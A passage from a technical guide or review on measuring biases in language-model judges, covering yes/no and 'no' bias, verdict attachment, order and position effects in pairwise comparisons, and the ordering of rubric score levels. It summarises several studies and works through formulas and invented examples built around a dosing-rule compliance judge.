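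The published counts may be mislabelled. The paper's text describes the "disagree" answers as inverted, but its table labels them as plain "yes" and "no". If the table's labels were reversed, z and b would swap values, and b for Llama-3.3-70B would become −0.54. GPT-4o's results suggest that the printed labels are correct. By those labels, it disagreed with 61% of the false claims that a sentence was a definition and 19% of the true ones. With the labels swapped, most of these answers would be wrong, although it was right 87% of the time when asked whether it agreed.

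Every yes/no prompt also listed "Yes" before "No" at the end, and Braun tested only one prompt per phrasing. The recomputation is good reason to doubt a general preference for "no", but weaker evidence for a preference for the word "yes".

### Answering "no" when the model does not know

Other research, on "negative bias", finds that models answer "no" too often when they lack the knowledge to answer. Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, compared yes/no questions with a choice between two statements that expressed the same answers. For each format, they subtracted the accuracy on questions whose correct answer was "yes" from the accuracy on questions whose correct answer was "no". Their negative bias score was half the difference between the two formats. A positive score means that the model gives more negative answers in the yes/no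 format than the content explains.

One study tested GPT-4o and three smaller open models on seven sets of factual questions, sorting the facts by whether each model's knowledge of them was correct, wrong or missing. GPT-4o's bias score was about 0.05 where its knowledge was correct and 0.21 where it was missing. Across all four models, the score for missing knowledge was positive in 24 of the 28 combinations of model and question set.

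Supplying the relevant passage reduced the bias, as did allowing the answer "Unanswerable", meaning "I don't know". With that option, GPT-4o's accuracy gap between "no" and "yes" questions on missing facts fell from 0.27 to about zero. But Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, lost 60% of its correct "no" answers on facts it had learned when the option was available, compared with 7% for GPT-4o.

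Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons in writing before it answers, mostly raised the score. GPT-4o once correctly answered "yes" when asked directly whether the author of a certain novel had attended the University of Toronto. When it reasoned first, it named the author, noted that there was no widely available information about his attending, and switched to a negative answer. But the score can rise without any increase in "no" answers. On facts Qwen lacked, reasoning narrowed its gap in the yes/no format only from 0.83 to 0.79, and the score rose because the gap in the two-statement format disappeared.

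A compliance judge usually has the text in front of it, which resembles the condition where the bias was weaker. But what counts as "individual" dosing advice may still be unclear. If the judge treats missing evidence as a reason to answer "no", it will fail the ibuprofen reply when asked whether the reply complies and pass it when asked whether the reply violates the rule, giving a negative b. Song and colleagues can't show this directly, because they never reversed the proposition. In most cases, though, three of the four models leaned less toward "no" when they could pick a letter for "Yes" or "No", which suggests that writing the word contributes to the bias.

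### Negative judgments and the word "no"

Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, tried to separate a negative judgment from the word "no". Five models, each playing survey respondents with given backgrounds, judged whether 213 news headlines were positive or negative. The share judged positive depended on the form of the answer:

| Form of the answer | Judged positive |
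|---|---|
| Scale from 1 to 6 | 39.9% |
| Letters K and L, with their meanings swapped in half of the trials | 24.6% |
| "Is this headline positive?" ("yes" means positive) | 23.2% |
| "Is this headline negative?" ("no" means positive) | 59.3% |

The word "no" can't explain the drop from the scale to the letters. Lu and colleagues infer that a forced choice makes the models more negative and that the models also prefer the word "no". For the two yes/no questions, b = 0.232 − 0.593, or −0.36.

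The preference for "no" is uneven, however. Compared with the letters, "Is this headline positive?" changed the result by less than 2 points, while "Is this headline negative?" changed it by almost 35. A constant pull toward "no" should have moved both. Headlines that are neither positive nor negative could explain the difference instead. If 23% were clearly positive, 41% clearly negative and 36% neither, a judge that answered "no" to both questions about the last group would produce these figures without preferring either word. The prompts told the models which answer stood for which sentiment, but a model might still have answered the literal question.

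In a companion experiment, the same models supported 74.5% of value statements when answering on a scale, 60.7% when answering "yes" or "no", and 58.7% to 65.7% when the digits 0 and 1 replaced those words. Support also fell from the scale level with the digits, so the word "no" can't account for most of the drop here either.

### "Should" and "should not"

The largest recent audit of this kind, Elkins and Chun's *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026), gave 14 moral dilemmas to 16 models. Each dilemma was followed by a proposal such as "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store", and the model had to answer "agree" or "disagree". The audit also used two more complicated wordings and sampled each combination 30 times.

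If p0 and p1 are the rates of agreement with "should" and "should not", the paper's measure, p0 + p1 − 1, equals b. It was −0.08 for eight US commercial models, +0.16 for four Chinese models and −0.54 for four small open models. The paper describes the models with the largest deviations as the most "acquiescent", but a negative value means a pull toward no. The small models agreed with "should" 24% of the time and with "should not" 23% of the time, so they mostly rejected both.

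A model that ignored the word "not" would give nearly the same result. If it agreed 24% of the time under either wording, b would be 2 × 0.24 − 1 = −0.52. But ignoring "not" can't fully explain the result, because in the robbery dilemma the small models agreed with robbing 52% of the time and never agreed with not robbing.

"Should" and "should not" aren't strict opposites, since an action can be permissible without being required. Elkins and Chun consider this gap unimportant, because human coders found such a view in only one of 198 responses. But the coders classed another 23 responses as uncertain or as refusals, and a forced choice has to record those as one answer or the other. In 26 responses the written reasoning contradicted the chosen answer, and 21 of these came from the small models, so the small models' answers are poor evidence of any settled preference.

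The averages also hide large swings within the same group of models. On the robbery dilemma, the US models agreed with robbing 40% of the time and with not robbing 2% of the time, a b of −0.58. On the medical dilemmas, the commercial models together agreed with "should" 41% of the time and with "should not" 93% of the time, a b of +0.34. A model that often contradicts itself in both directions can therefore still average near zero.

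### Why the published signs disagree

Older work found a pull toward agreement. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 a 50-item personality questionnaire that included items for opposite traits, such as introversion and extraversion. Their "agree bias" was 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for the other two, where a respondent that always agreed would score 4. Dividing these scores by 4 puts them on the scale of b.

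| Study | Material | b |
|---|---|---|
| Sühr and colleagues | Personality items | +0.15 to +0.38 |
| Braun, recomputed | English legal tasks | −0.02 to +0.30 |
| Lu and colleagues | Headlines | −0.36 |
| Elkins and Chun, Chinese models | Moral dilemmas | +0.16 |
| Elkins and Chun, US models | Moral dilemmas | −0.08 |
| Elkins and Chun, small open models | Moral dilemmas | −0.54 |

Differences between models can't explain all of this, because the August 2024 release of GPT-4o was tested in three of the studies. It showed no pull in the English legal tasks, had a b of +0.32 on Polish clauses, and tended toward "no" on facts it lacked. It was also one of the five models that produced the −0.36 on headlines.

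The material probably matters more. "No" is a natural answer to both questions about a neutral headline, while someone who is somewhat outgoing can mildly agree with two opposite personality items. A model that misreads negation gets a negative b if it rejects most propositions and a positive b if it accepts most. Some of the disagreement also comes from the choice of baseline, since Braun's "no" bias depends on comparing yes/no answers with a neutral prompt that favoured option A.

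None of these studies had a model judge whether a text complied with a written rule. The legal tasks come closest, but Braun reversed their questions by using "disagree" rather than by asking about the opposite verdict. The published signs of b therefore don't reliably predict the sign for a particular compliance judge. Measuring b on 200 of the texts it judges takes 400 calls and no labels, and the tester should repeat the measurement whenever the rule, the wording or the model changes.

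## Separating the answer word, its position and the verdict

Asking a question both ways can reveal a bias toward "yes", but not its cause. If the prompt ends with "Answer only Yes or No", a model that answers "Yes" uses a particular word, picks the first option and affirms the proposition in the question.

To find the cause, a tester needs a crossed design, in which prompts vary the answer word, its position and the proposition independently. Huang (2026) built one for moral questions in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, and the same steps work for a written rule.

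### Reversing the order of the options

The first step takes four prompts, because each of the two questions ends once with "Answer only Yes or No" and once with "Answer only No or Yes". The tester computes the pull toward "yes" (b in the previous section) separately for each order.

Suppose the pull is 0.30 when "Yes" comes first and 0.10 when "No" comes first. A pull toward the first option favours "yes" in one order and "no" in the other, while a pull toward the word "yes" stays the same. Half the difference is therefore the position term, and the average is the word term:

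position = (0.30 − 0.10)/2 = 0.10

word = (0.30 + 0.10)/2 = 0.20

The 0.20 and the 0.10 add up to the 0.30 that an ordinary flip test with "Yes" first would measure. Using each order half the time would cancel the 0.10 and leave the 0.20.

The word itself may contribute little to that 0.20. In all four prompts, "yes" also affirms the proposition, so the word term combines a bias toward the word with a bias toward affirming.

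### Replacing "yes" and "no" with letters

In the second step, the judge answers with a letter, and the letter that stands for "yes" varies between prompts. Two questions, two letter assignments and two orders make eight prompts. The table lists them for the dosing rule, with invented results for a batch of replies.

| Question | End of the prompt: "Answer only with a letter:" | Share of answers meaning "yes" |
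|---|---|---|
| Does the reply comply with the rule? | A for yes or B for no | 0.82 |
| Does the reply comply with the rule? | B for no or A for yes | 0.72 |
| Does the reply comply with the rule? | B for yes or A for no | 0.78 |
| Does the reply comply with the rule? | A for no or B for yes | 0.68 |
| Does the reply violate the rule? | A for yes or B for no | 0.52 |
| Does the reply violate the rule? | B for no or A for yes | 0.42 |
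| Does the reply violate the rule? | B for yes or A for no | 0.48 |
| Does the reply violate the rule? | A for no or B for yes | 0.38 |

A judge that goes by content alone affirms exactly one of two opposite questions, so its "yes" answers average 0.50 over the eight prompts. Here they average 0.60. Verdict attachment, the pull toward affirming that remains after the letters and the order cancel out, is twice that average minus one:

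verdict attachment = 2 × 0.60 − 1 = 0.20

Each of the other quantities is the difference between two averages, each taken over four prompts. The rate of "yes" answers averages 0.62 when A stands for "yes" and 0.58 when B does, a bias of 0.04 toward the letter A. It averages 0.65 when the "yes" option comes first and 0.55 when it comes second, a bias of 0.10 toward the first option. It averages 0.75 on the compliance questions and 0.45 on the violation questions. This difference of 0.30 comes from the content and corresponds to a pass rate of 65%.

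In this example the judge leans toward affirming by 0.20 when it answers with letters, the same as the word term with "yes" and "no". Removing the words from the answer did not change the lean, so they probably did not cause it. A verdict attachment near zero would have suggested that they did.

Verdict attachment is the closest of these measures to acquiescence bias in the strict sense. It doesn't capture a low threshold for compliance, which raises the pass rate under all eight prompts and is therefore counted in the content figure. The model answers with letters, but the prompts, like Huang's, still define those letters with the words "yes" and "no".

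### The experiment on moral dilemmas

Huang used 20 published dilemmas about topics such as sacrificing one person to save others, redistributing money and assisted dying. In each, one option breaks a moral rule for the greater good and the other follows the rule. Each dilemma had 12 pairs of main prompts, and the prompts in a pair differed only in whether the question about the rule-breaking option used "Do you APPROVE" or "Do you OPPOSE". Some models refused to answer two dilemmas about a vet, so the main results come from the other 18.

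The study covered ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in 23 configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting. Its 1.35 million separate requests give precise averages for each dilemma, but the confidence intervals are still based on at most 18 dilemmas.

Huang also measured each model's stance without asking for a yes or no. In 24 rating prompts, the models scored each course of action on a scale of 0 to 10 or 0 to 100. The wording varied, and the high end of the scale meant "acceptable" in some prompts and "unacceptable" in others. The model's stance, θ, is the average acceptability of the first course minus that of the second, after rescaling both to run from 0 to 1. If a model rates the acceptability of stealing a medicine 7 out of 10 and of not stealing it 4 out of 10, θ is 0.3. A θ near zero means the model is undecided on that dilemma. Between equivalent rating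 prompts, θ typically differed by about 0.14, far less than the largest biases in the yes/no answers.

### Two models with opposite profiles

The table shows some of the configurations. "Total" is the pull toward "yes" in an ordinary flip test with "yes" first, and it equals the word term plus the position term. Verdict attachment comes from the separate prompts with A and B.

| Configuration | Total | Word | Position | Verdict attachment |
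|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| Claude Opus 5, no reasoning | −0.32 | −0.23 | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no reasoning | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no reasoning | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, low reasoning | +0.19 | +0.18 | +0.01 | +0.32 |
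| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, high reasoning | +0.03 | −0.02 | +0.05 | +0.01 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, answered "no" to nearly everything when "yes" came first, whether the question was about approving or opposing a proposition. Most of this bias was toward the word "no", and a smaller part was toward the second option. When the answers were letters instead of "yes" and "no", the model no longer leaned toward rejecting the proposition.

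A model that neither approves of an action nor opposes it could honestly answer "no" twice, as with the neutral headlines in the study by Lu and colleagues. But such a model should also pick the letter for "no" twice, and Sonnet 4.5 didn't. It again strongly favored the negative answer when the labels were "I do" and "I do not" (−0.60) or the Chinese words for yes and no (−0.71), though those figures come from only nine and eight dilemmas, respectively. These results suggest a real word bias.

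The exact size of the effect is less certain. Only 736 of the 1,728 planned sets of matched yes/no answers were fully readable, and most of the unreadable answers came from prompts with "no" first. The figure for letters is based on 11 dilemmas.

GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model from 2026, has the opposite profile. Its total and its word term are both close to zero, so it would pass a flip test even with both orders balanced. But it leaned strongly toward affirming when it answered with letters. Huang's averages imply that it answered "yes" to 57% of the "approve" questions and 85% of the "oppose" questions. Randomly misreading "oppose" as "approve" can't explain this, because that would produce a pull of at most 0.15 by the formula in the previous section. The result also held with other labels, at +0.38 for the digits 1 and 2 and +0.39 for plus and minus signs.

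Huang concludes that a balanced flip test passes exactly the models whose largest bias it can't detect. This is true of the letter prompts but may not be true of a judge that answers in words. In a yes/no question, saying "yes" and affirming are the same act, so the word term already includes any verdict attachment. Luna's word term is −0.03, so either a pull of about −0.45 toward the word "no" cancels the attachment, or the attachment mostly arises when the prompt defines special labels for the answers.

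Results with the other labels support the second explanation. Luna had almost no pull toward either Chinese word (+0.02), and it leaned toward "I do" over "I do not" (+0.29). If the second explanation is right, a yes/no judge built on Luna is about as balanced as the flip test indicates, and switching it to letters to avoid word bias would create a bias.

### Rewriting the whole question

Luna's profile also depends on how the question reverses the proposition. Huang repeated the experiment on three configurations with fully rewritten questions. One question asked about taking the first course and the other about taking the second, instead of asking whether the model approved or opposed the same course.

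| Luna, no reasoning | "Approve" or "oppose" | Whole question rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Total | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| Word | −0.03 | −0.29 |
| Verdict attachment (A and B) | +0.42 | +0.13 |

The new verdict attachment has a 95% interval from −0.03 to +0.28, so it may be zero. Luna passed an ordinary flip test before, but the same test would now show a clear pull toward "no". For Sonnet 4.5, the same change only made the existing word term more negative, from −0.70 to −0.85.

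These differences are much larger than the variation between repeated runs. When Huang repeated identical prompts days later, Luna gave the same answer only 86% of the time, but its average stance across dilemmas moved by just 0.001.

For a compliance judge, the pair "Does the reply comply?" and "Does the reply violate?" resembles the one-word change, while "Should the moderator allow this reply?" and "Should the moderator block this reply?" resembles the full rewrite. Testing a judge with one pair therefore doesn't establish that it is reliable when used with the other.

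### Why easy cases hide the bias

When a model had a clear view of a dilemma, the form of the question barely affected its answers. The two forms came apart on dilemmas where θ was near zero. Huang described this with a curve that has two parameters:

p+ = σ((θ + m)/s)

p− = σ((θ − m)/s)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns log-odds into a probability, and p+ and p− are the probabilities of endorsing the first course under the two forms of the question. The susceptibility m is how far the form of the question shifts the tipping point, in units of θ. The parameter s is how gradually the answers change around that point, so a small s means a sharp change. In the log-odds of the previous section, θ/s is the content value and m/s is the pull.

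For a judge with m = 0.10 and s = 0.20, a text at θ = 0 passes 62% of the time under one question and 38% under the other, so b is 0.24. At θ = 0.8, the rates are 98.9% and 97.1%, and b is 0.02. The same judge therefore has an average b of 0.04 on a test set with nine texts in ten at 0.8 and the rest at 0, but 0.13 on a test set split evenly between the two.

The fit also shows that a small total can have several explanations:

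- GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning had a total of +0.01, and 17 of the 18 dilemmas were close calls for it. A large susceptibility would probably have shown up, although its m of −0.03 has an interval from −0.12 to +0.09.
- Gemini 3 Flash had a total of −0.03, but only three dilemmas were close calls. The fitted curve implies a word pull of about −0.53 on a perfectly balanced dilemma, partly offset by a pull toward the first option. With so few close calls, that estimate is rough.
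- Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning had a total of −0.04, but it switched so abruptly between "yes" and "no" that the dilemmas could barely test its susceptibility.

Huang tested the fitted curve by predicting how Claude Haiku 4.5 would answer ten new dilemmas before reading any of its yes/no answers. The predicted word term was −0.44 and the observed one was −0.49. The predicted position term was −0.37 and the observed one was −0.32, but reusing the average from the original dilemmas would have come closer. Predictions for single dilemmas were poor, correlating with the observed values at 0.20 for word and 0.39 for position. The curve is therefore useful for choosing a test set and interpreting an average, but it provides weak support for correcting a single verdict.

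A tester can apply the same idea to a rule by first collecting graded ratings of how well each reply complies, using several wordings. The tester should then include many replies rated near the middle, such as the ibuprofen reply, and report b for them separately.

### What reasoning changes

Reasoning before the answer reduced the largest pulls. With a budget of 8,000 reasoning tokens, the total went from −0.91 to −0.22 for Sonnet 4.5 and from −0.74 to −0.42 for Haiku 4.5. With maximum reasoning, the total for Opus 5 went from −0.32 to −0.04.

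The reduction didn't extend to every model or every component. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning nearly removed the position term (−0.13 to −0.02) but left the word term about where it was (−0.15 to −0.16). GPT-5.4 mini's total worsened from +0.01 without reasoning to +0.19 at low effort, then fell to +0.11 at high effort. Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.32 and then +0.22 across the three settings, but its total hardly moved (−0.08, −0.07 and −0.09), so the total alone would not have shown the improvement.

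Some of the reduction may come from the models being more decisive. In Haiku 4.5, the susceptibility m for the answer word fell by 59% with reasoning, but s fell by 63%, so the pull in log-odds didn't shrink (−1.11 without reasoning, −1.21 with it). The model had fewer close calls, but the form of the question affected the remaining ones as much as before. Sonnet 4.5 appears to have improved on close calls as well as having fewer of them, though its fit without reasoning is too loose to say by how much.

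Asking a model to reason also doesn't guarantee that it will. At low effort, Claude Sonnet 5 used no reasoning tokens in 99% of its calls, and Luna used none in 61%. In one configuration, Sonnet 4.6 typically used seven reasoning tokens out of a budget of 8,000. A developer who turns on reasoning to reduce bias should check how many reasoning tokens the judge uses.

### Free text and a second model

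The judge can also answer without fixed words or labels. Huang had 21 of the configurations state in their own words what they would do, and gave the answers to two other models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Each transcriber recorded the course of action chosen in each answer, or that there was no clear choice.

The two transcribers found the same clear decision in 97.5% of the 23,035 answers. Where both gave a reading, they agreed 99.3% of the time, and all 159 disagreements were about whether the answer contained a decision. Swapping the order of the transcriber's options, or replacing its labels with neutral ones, reversed no decisions. Huang read 120 of the hardest answers without seeing the transcribers' labels. He and the OpenAI model agreed on 78% of these, and only one disagreement was about the direction of the decision.

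The transcribers are the same sort of model that showed large biases on the dilemmas. But a sentence like "I would not sign the order" is easy to interpret, and the form of a question has little effect on easy cases.

For the ibuprofen reply, the judge might write, "The reply used her weight to approve a dose, so it breaks the rule." A second model would then record "violates". If the judge wrote that the reply "is mostly fine but could be more careful", the second model could record no clear verdict and pass the case to a person. This method takes at least two model calls per text.

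High agreement between transcribers shows that the answers were clear, but not that the judgments were sound. Across dilemmas, the free-text decisions had a median correlation of 0.87 with the graded scale, so both ranked the dilemmas in much the same order. But correlation is unaffected by a constant shift, so a judge could rank texts correctly in free text and still pass too many. Free text therefore needs the same check against human labels as any other format.

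### From moral dilemmas to written rules

These numbers don't transfer directly to a compliance judge. Huang's models reported their own attitudes to moral conflicts without a right answer, while a compliance judge applies a written rule to a text, and many of its cases should be clear. If so, its biases would be smaller on average than those of Huang's models, but close calls would still be vulnerable. The dilemmas are also well known, so the models may have been trained on them.

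A search for a study that crosses polarity, labels and order on a written rule or rubric found none. Several recent studies vary some of these features:

- *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) renumbered the levels of grading rubrics in reverse and kept each level's definition. After converting the scores back, it compared the judges' agreement across the two numberings with their agreement across two identical runs. In none of 35 combinations of judge and test set did the reversed rubric give higher agreement. This separates a pull toward certain numbers from the meaning of the levels, but doesn't involve a yes or no.
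- Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, changed the order in which a rubric lists its scores and found that models favour scores in certain places. They didn't reverse the question.
- *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) combined two orders of a pair of answers with three wordings of the judging criteria. The first answer always carried the label A, so the design can't tell a preference for the letter from a preference for the first place.

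The full test requires no labelled texts. Running the four yes/no prompts and the eight letter prompts on 200 replies takes 2,400 calls. A developer who will only use "yes" and "no" can stop after the first four prompts, because the total bias they measure already includes every bias that affects verdicts in that format. The letter prompts are worth the extra calls for finding the cause of the bias or choosing a different format.

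The results can also go out of date without an announced change to the model. Huang compared answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June and August 2026 under the same model name. One measure of its order effect shrank from −0.18 to −0.09, but the total from the simple flip test was −0.27 both times, so repeating only that test would have missed the change.

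## Testing for position bias in comparisons and answer lists

Developers also use judges to compare two replies under one rule, for example when choosing between two versions of a chatbot. One reply has to come first in the prompt, and many judges favour a reply because of its position. The order of a list inside the prompt, such as the levels of a scale or a series of criteria, can also bias a judge that reads only one text.

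### The swap test

A tester can check for position bias by giving the judge each pair of replies twice, swapping their order the second time. For the dosing rule, a pair might be the ibuprofen reply and one that only refers the user to the packet and a pharmacist. A judge that decides by content picks the same reply both times.

With n pairs, let F be the number on which the judge picks the first reply both times, and S the number on which it picks the second reply both times. Then

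flip rate = (F + S) / n

share of flips toward first place = F / (F + S)

net lean toward first place = (F − S) / n

Suppose two judges compare the replies of an old and a new chatbot to the same 100 requests:

| Verdicts over the two orders | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| New chatbot's reply both times | 40 | 40 |
| Old chatbot's reply both times | 30 | 30 |
| First reply both times | 27 | 4 |
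| Second reply both times | 3 | 26 |

Both judges have a flip rate of 30%, with a 95% interval of about ±9 points. But 90% of Judge 1's flips go toward the first reply, compared with 13% of Judge 2's, so their net leans are +0.24 and −0.22.

The new chatbot would have won 67 comparisons with Judge 1 but only 44 with Judge 2 if the tester had always put its reply first. Averaged over both orders, it wins 55 with either judge. A tester who knew only the flip rate could not tell whether the one-order result was too high or too low.

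### Separating position from noise

A judge can give different verdicts when the same prompt runs twice, so some flips have nothing to do with position. To estimate how many, the tester should also repeat each prompt unchanged and measure repetition stability, the share of verdicts that stay the same. If 4% of verdicts change between identical runs, roughly 4 of the 30 flips in the example are probably noise.

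For a single pair, let p₁ be the probability that the judge picks a given reply when it comes first, and p₂ the probability that it picks the same reply when it comes second. If the runs are independent,

expected flip rate = p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)

expected flip rate − expected rate of change between identical runs = (p₁ − p₂)²

expected net lean = p₁ − p₂

The second line uses the rate of change averaged over the two orders. With p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.4, the judge flips 52% of the time when the order is swapped, but it would also change its verdict 48% of the time if given the same prompt again, so the flip rate is nearly all noise. Noise doesn't inflate the net lean, which is 0.20 here, because it produces as many flips toward the first reply as toward the second. A tester who can report only one number for position bias should choose the net lean, although opposite biases on different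 kinds of pairs can also cancel out.

### A model with an order term

For a judge that exposes token probabilities, the tester can separate content from position on one pair. Call the replies X and Y. Let g be the log-odds of picking X from content alone, and let h be the pull toward the first place. Then

log-odds of X when X comes first = g + h

log-odds of X when X comes second = g − h

Half the sum of the two measurements gives g, the preference based on content, and half their difference gives h, the effect of position. Suppose the log-odds of choosing X are 0.4 when it comes first and −1.6 when it comes second. Then g = −0.6 and h = 1.0, so the judge slightly prefers Y on content but favors X when X comes first. Testing only the order with X first gives g + h, which isn't enough to separate content preference from position bias.

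Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, extend this to judges that can also declare a tie. When X comes first, the probabilities of the three answers are proportional to

X: e^((g + h)/2)

tie: e^τ

Y: e^(−(g + h)/2)

Here τ is larger when the judge is more inclined to call the pair a tie. When X comes second, h changes sign. The tie term drops out of the log-odds of X against Y, so the tester can still identify g and h from the two orders. When a judge gives only written answers, the tester has to fit the model to many pairs.

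The tie option matters when the judge applies a rule, because both replies may comply. Zhang and colleagues prove that you can't tell from forced choices how many pairs are really ties. A judge that picks X 60% of the time could prefer X in 60% of cases and Y in the rest, or it could prefer X in 20%, have no preference in the other 80%, and split those evenly.

Position bias, like the bias toward "yes", matters most in close cases. With h = 1.0, a judge that doesn't prefer either reply's content picks the first one 73% of the time. If one reply is better by g = 4, the judge picks it 99% of the time when it comes first and 95% when it comes second.

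### How often verdicts flip

The swap test became common practice for language models after Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn chat questions, in 2023. According to Xu and colleagues, the MT-Bench paper found that strong judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time. The MT-Bench paper also described position bias and suggested judging each pair in both orders as a remedy.

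In a much larger study, *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Study of Position Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) collected over 150,000 verdicts from 15 judges on 22 tasks, using answers from about 40 models. They measured how stable the verdicts were on repetition, how consistent they were between the two orders, and whether the judge favoured one place over the other. They concluded that chance doesn't explain the bias and that it varies considerably between judges and tasks. The bias depended little on the length of the texts but strongly on the difference in quality between the two answers, as the order term predicts.

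Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, ran the swap test on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs designed to mislead judges. Qwen3-1.7B, a very small open model from Alibaba, changed its verdict on 32% of pairs. Four successive models from the Chinese company MiniMax changed theirs on 11.7% to 14.7%. The newest, M2.7, had the highest rate of the four, but a 3-point difference is within sampling error for a set this size.

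The study doesn't report the direction of these flips or a repeat-run baseline, but another of its experiments gives a rough idea of the noise. Yang and colleagues ran the same judge several times and measured how strongly its errors were correlated across runs. If a judge has accuracy a and its errors have correlation ρ, two runs disagree with probability 2a(1 − a)(1 − ρ). For Qwen3-1.7B, with an accuracy of 0.463 and the range of ρ reported for Qwen3 judges (0.944 to 0.972), two runs would disagree only 1% to 3% of the time, so nearly all of its flips come from the change in order.

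Noise is a bigger concern for the MiniMax figures. Their ρ was 0.664 to 0.706, and no judge in the study had an accuracy above 0.90 on LLMBar. By the same calculation, two runs would disagree at least 5% of the time, so noise could account for a large part of a 12% flip rate. However, the repeated runs used a more random setting than the main ones, so they probably overstate the noise.

Among eight judges, the more accurate ones tended to flip less often (a correlation of −0.957). Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because a judge that flips on a comparison is right in one order and wrong in the other. A flip rate of 32% therefore limits average accuracy to 84%.

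A model can have a low flip rate and still be inaccurate. Assuming Qwen3-1.7B was equally accurate in both orders, it picked the right reply both times on 30% of pairs and the wrong reply both times on 38%.

### Judges that favour the second reply

Zhang and colleagues also report the direction of the bias. They had three judges compare machine-written summaries of news articles in both orders and allowed ties. The summaries came from SummEval, which includes human ratings.

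| Judge | Order-affected pairs | First both times | Second both times | Other patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |
| GPT-4o mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |

The published counts have no stated denominator, but if they cover all 1,000 pairs in the set, the order of the summaries affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict on about 91% of pairs. In all but one of the pairs where it chose the same position in both orders, it chose the summary shown second.

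On the scale used above, the fitted order term h is about −4.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5, −1.1 for GPT-4o mini and −0.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Haiku would be equally likely to pick either summary only if it preferred the first by about 110 to 1 on content alone. For GPT-4o mini, the ratio is 3 to 1.

These values are approximate. For a simulated judge whose true order parameter was 2.0 on the paper's scale, the method estimated 1.40. The raw counts are therefore better evidence than the fitted values.

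The prompt also always called the first summary "Assistant A" and the second "Assistant B", so the judges may have favoured the letter B rather than the second position. Huang's experiment suggests that position matters at least for Haiku, which leaned toward the second option by 0.33 when the options were "yes" and "no", with no letters.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that combining several judges lets their opposing position effects cancel. But all three judges in this experiment leaned toward the second summary, so a vote among them would have kept part of the bias.

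### Why "first" or "last" is not a general law

Judges do not all favour the same position, so developers cannot apply one correction everywhere. The models in Braun's legal tasks overused option A, which always came first, while the judges of news summaries favoured the second text. Shi and colleagues also found that the bias depends on both the judge and the task.

In the order-term model, h is fitted and can have either sign, so there is no reason to expect the bias to have a common direction. None of these studies identifies what in a model's training produces h. A developer who changes the judge, or the kind of text it judges, should repeat the swap test rather than reuse the old result.

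### A judge that ignores the rule

A judge can pass the swap test without applying the rule. For instance, a judge that always picks the more helpful reply will pick the same one in either order. It will also look accurate if the more helpful reply is usually the one that follows the rule.

This is a concern for studies that compare a judge's choices with people's overall preferences. *C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) had Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, choose between two replies under principles such as "Choose the response that minimizes harm". The study applied each of 185 principles to 1,800 conversations and recorded whether each of the 333,000 choices matched the reply a person had preferred. The prompt contained three worked examples.

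Kyrychenko and colleagues randomised the order of the replies. This keeps position from systematically favouring one reply, but each choice still depends on the order in which the replies were shown.

Researchers found that positively worded principles ("most reliable") led to choices closer to people's preferences than negatively worded ones ("least unreliable"). The judge may have understood the positive wording better. Or it may have ignored the exact principle and picked the reply that seemed better overall, but the double negative occasionally confused it. Agreement with people's preferences can't distinguish these explanations, because people didn't choose according to the principle either.

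Testing a judge with an irrelevant rule can show how much its choices depend on the original rule. Suppose a judge picks the intended reply on 90% of pairs under a dosing rule. The tester then replaces that rule with one that has no bearing on either reply, such as "Choose the reply that uses British spelling" when neither contains a word with a distinct British form. A judge with no preference of its own would now pick the intended reply about half the time. If it still picks that reply 75% of the time, most of its apparent success doesn't depend on the dosing rule.

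The control rule has to be irrelevant to the choice between the replies. A different rule from the same document may favour the same reply for a good reason. For example, a reply that avoids dosing advice may also satisfy a rule about acknowledging uncertainty, so a high score under the mismatched rule would be partly correct. Reversing the original rule gives a stricter test. If the prompt asks for the reply that gives *more* individual dosing advice, a judge that applies the rule should switch its choice.

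### The order of score levels

When a judge scores a single text, the prompt usually lists what each score means. The judge picks a score from that list, and the score's position in the list can influence the choice.

Xu and colleagues tested this with six open models on four sets of texts. They presented a five-level scale in ten orders, so that each level appeared in each position twice. A judge that relied only on the level descriptions would therefore choose each position 20% of the time, regardless of the scores the texts deserved. The table shows how often five of the judges actually chose each position on news summaries (SummEval) and chatbot replies (Vicuna-Bench).

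| Judge | Summaries: first place | Summaries: last place | Chatbot replies: first place | Chatbot replies: last place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% | 26.4% | 16.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% | 20.4% | 20.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% | 19.2% | 21.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.6% | 24.3% | 23.1% | 19.0% |
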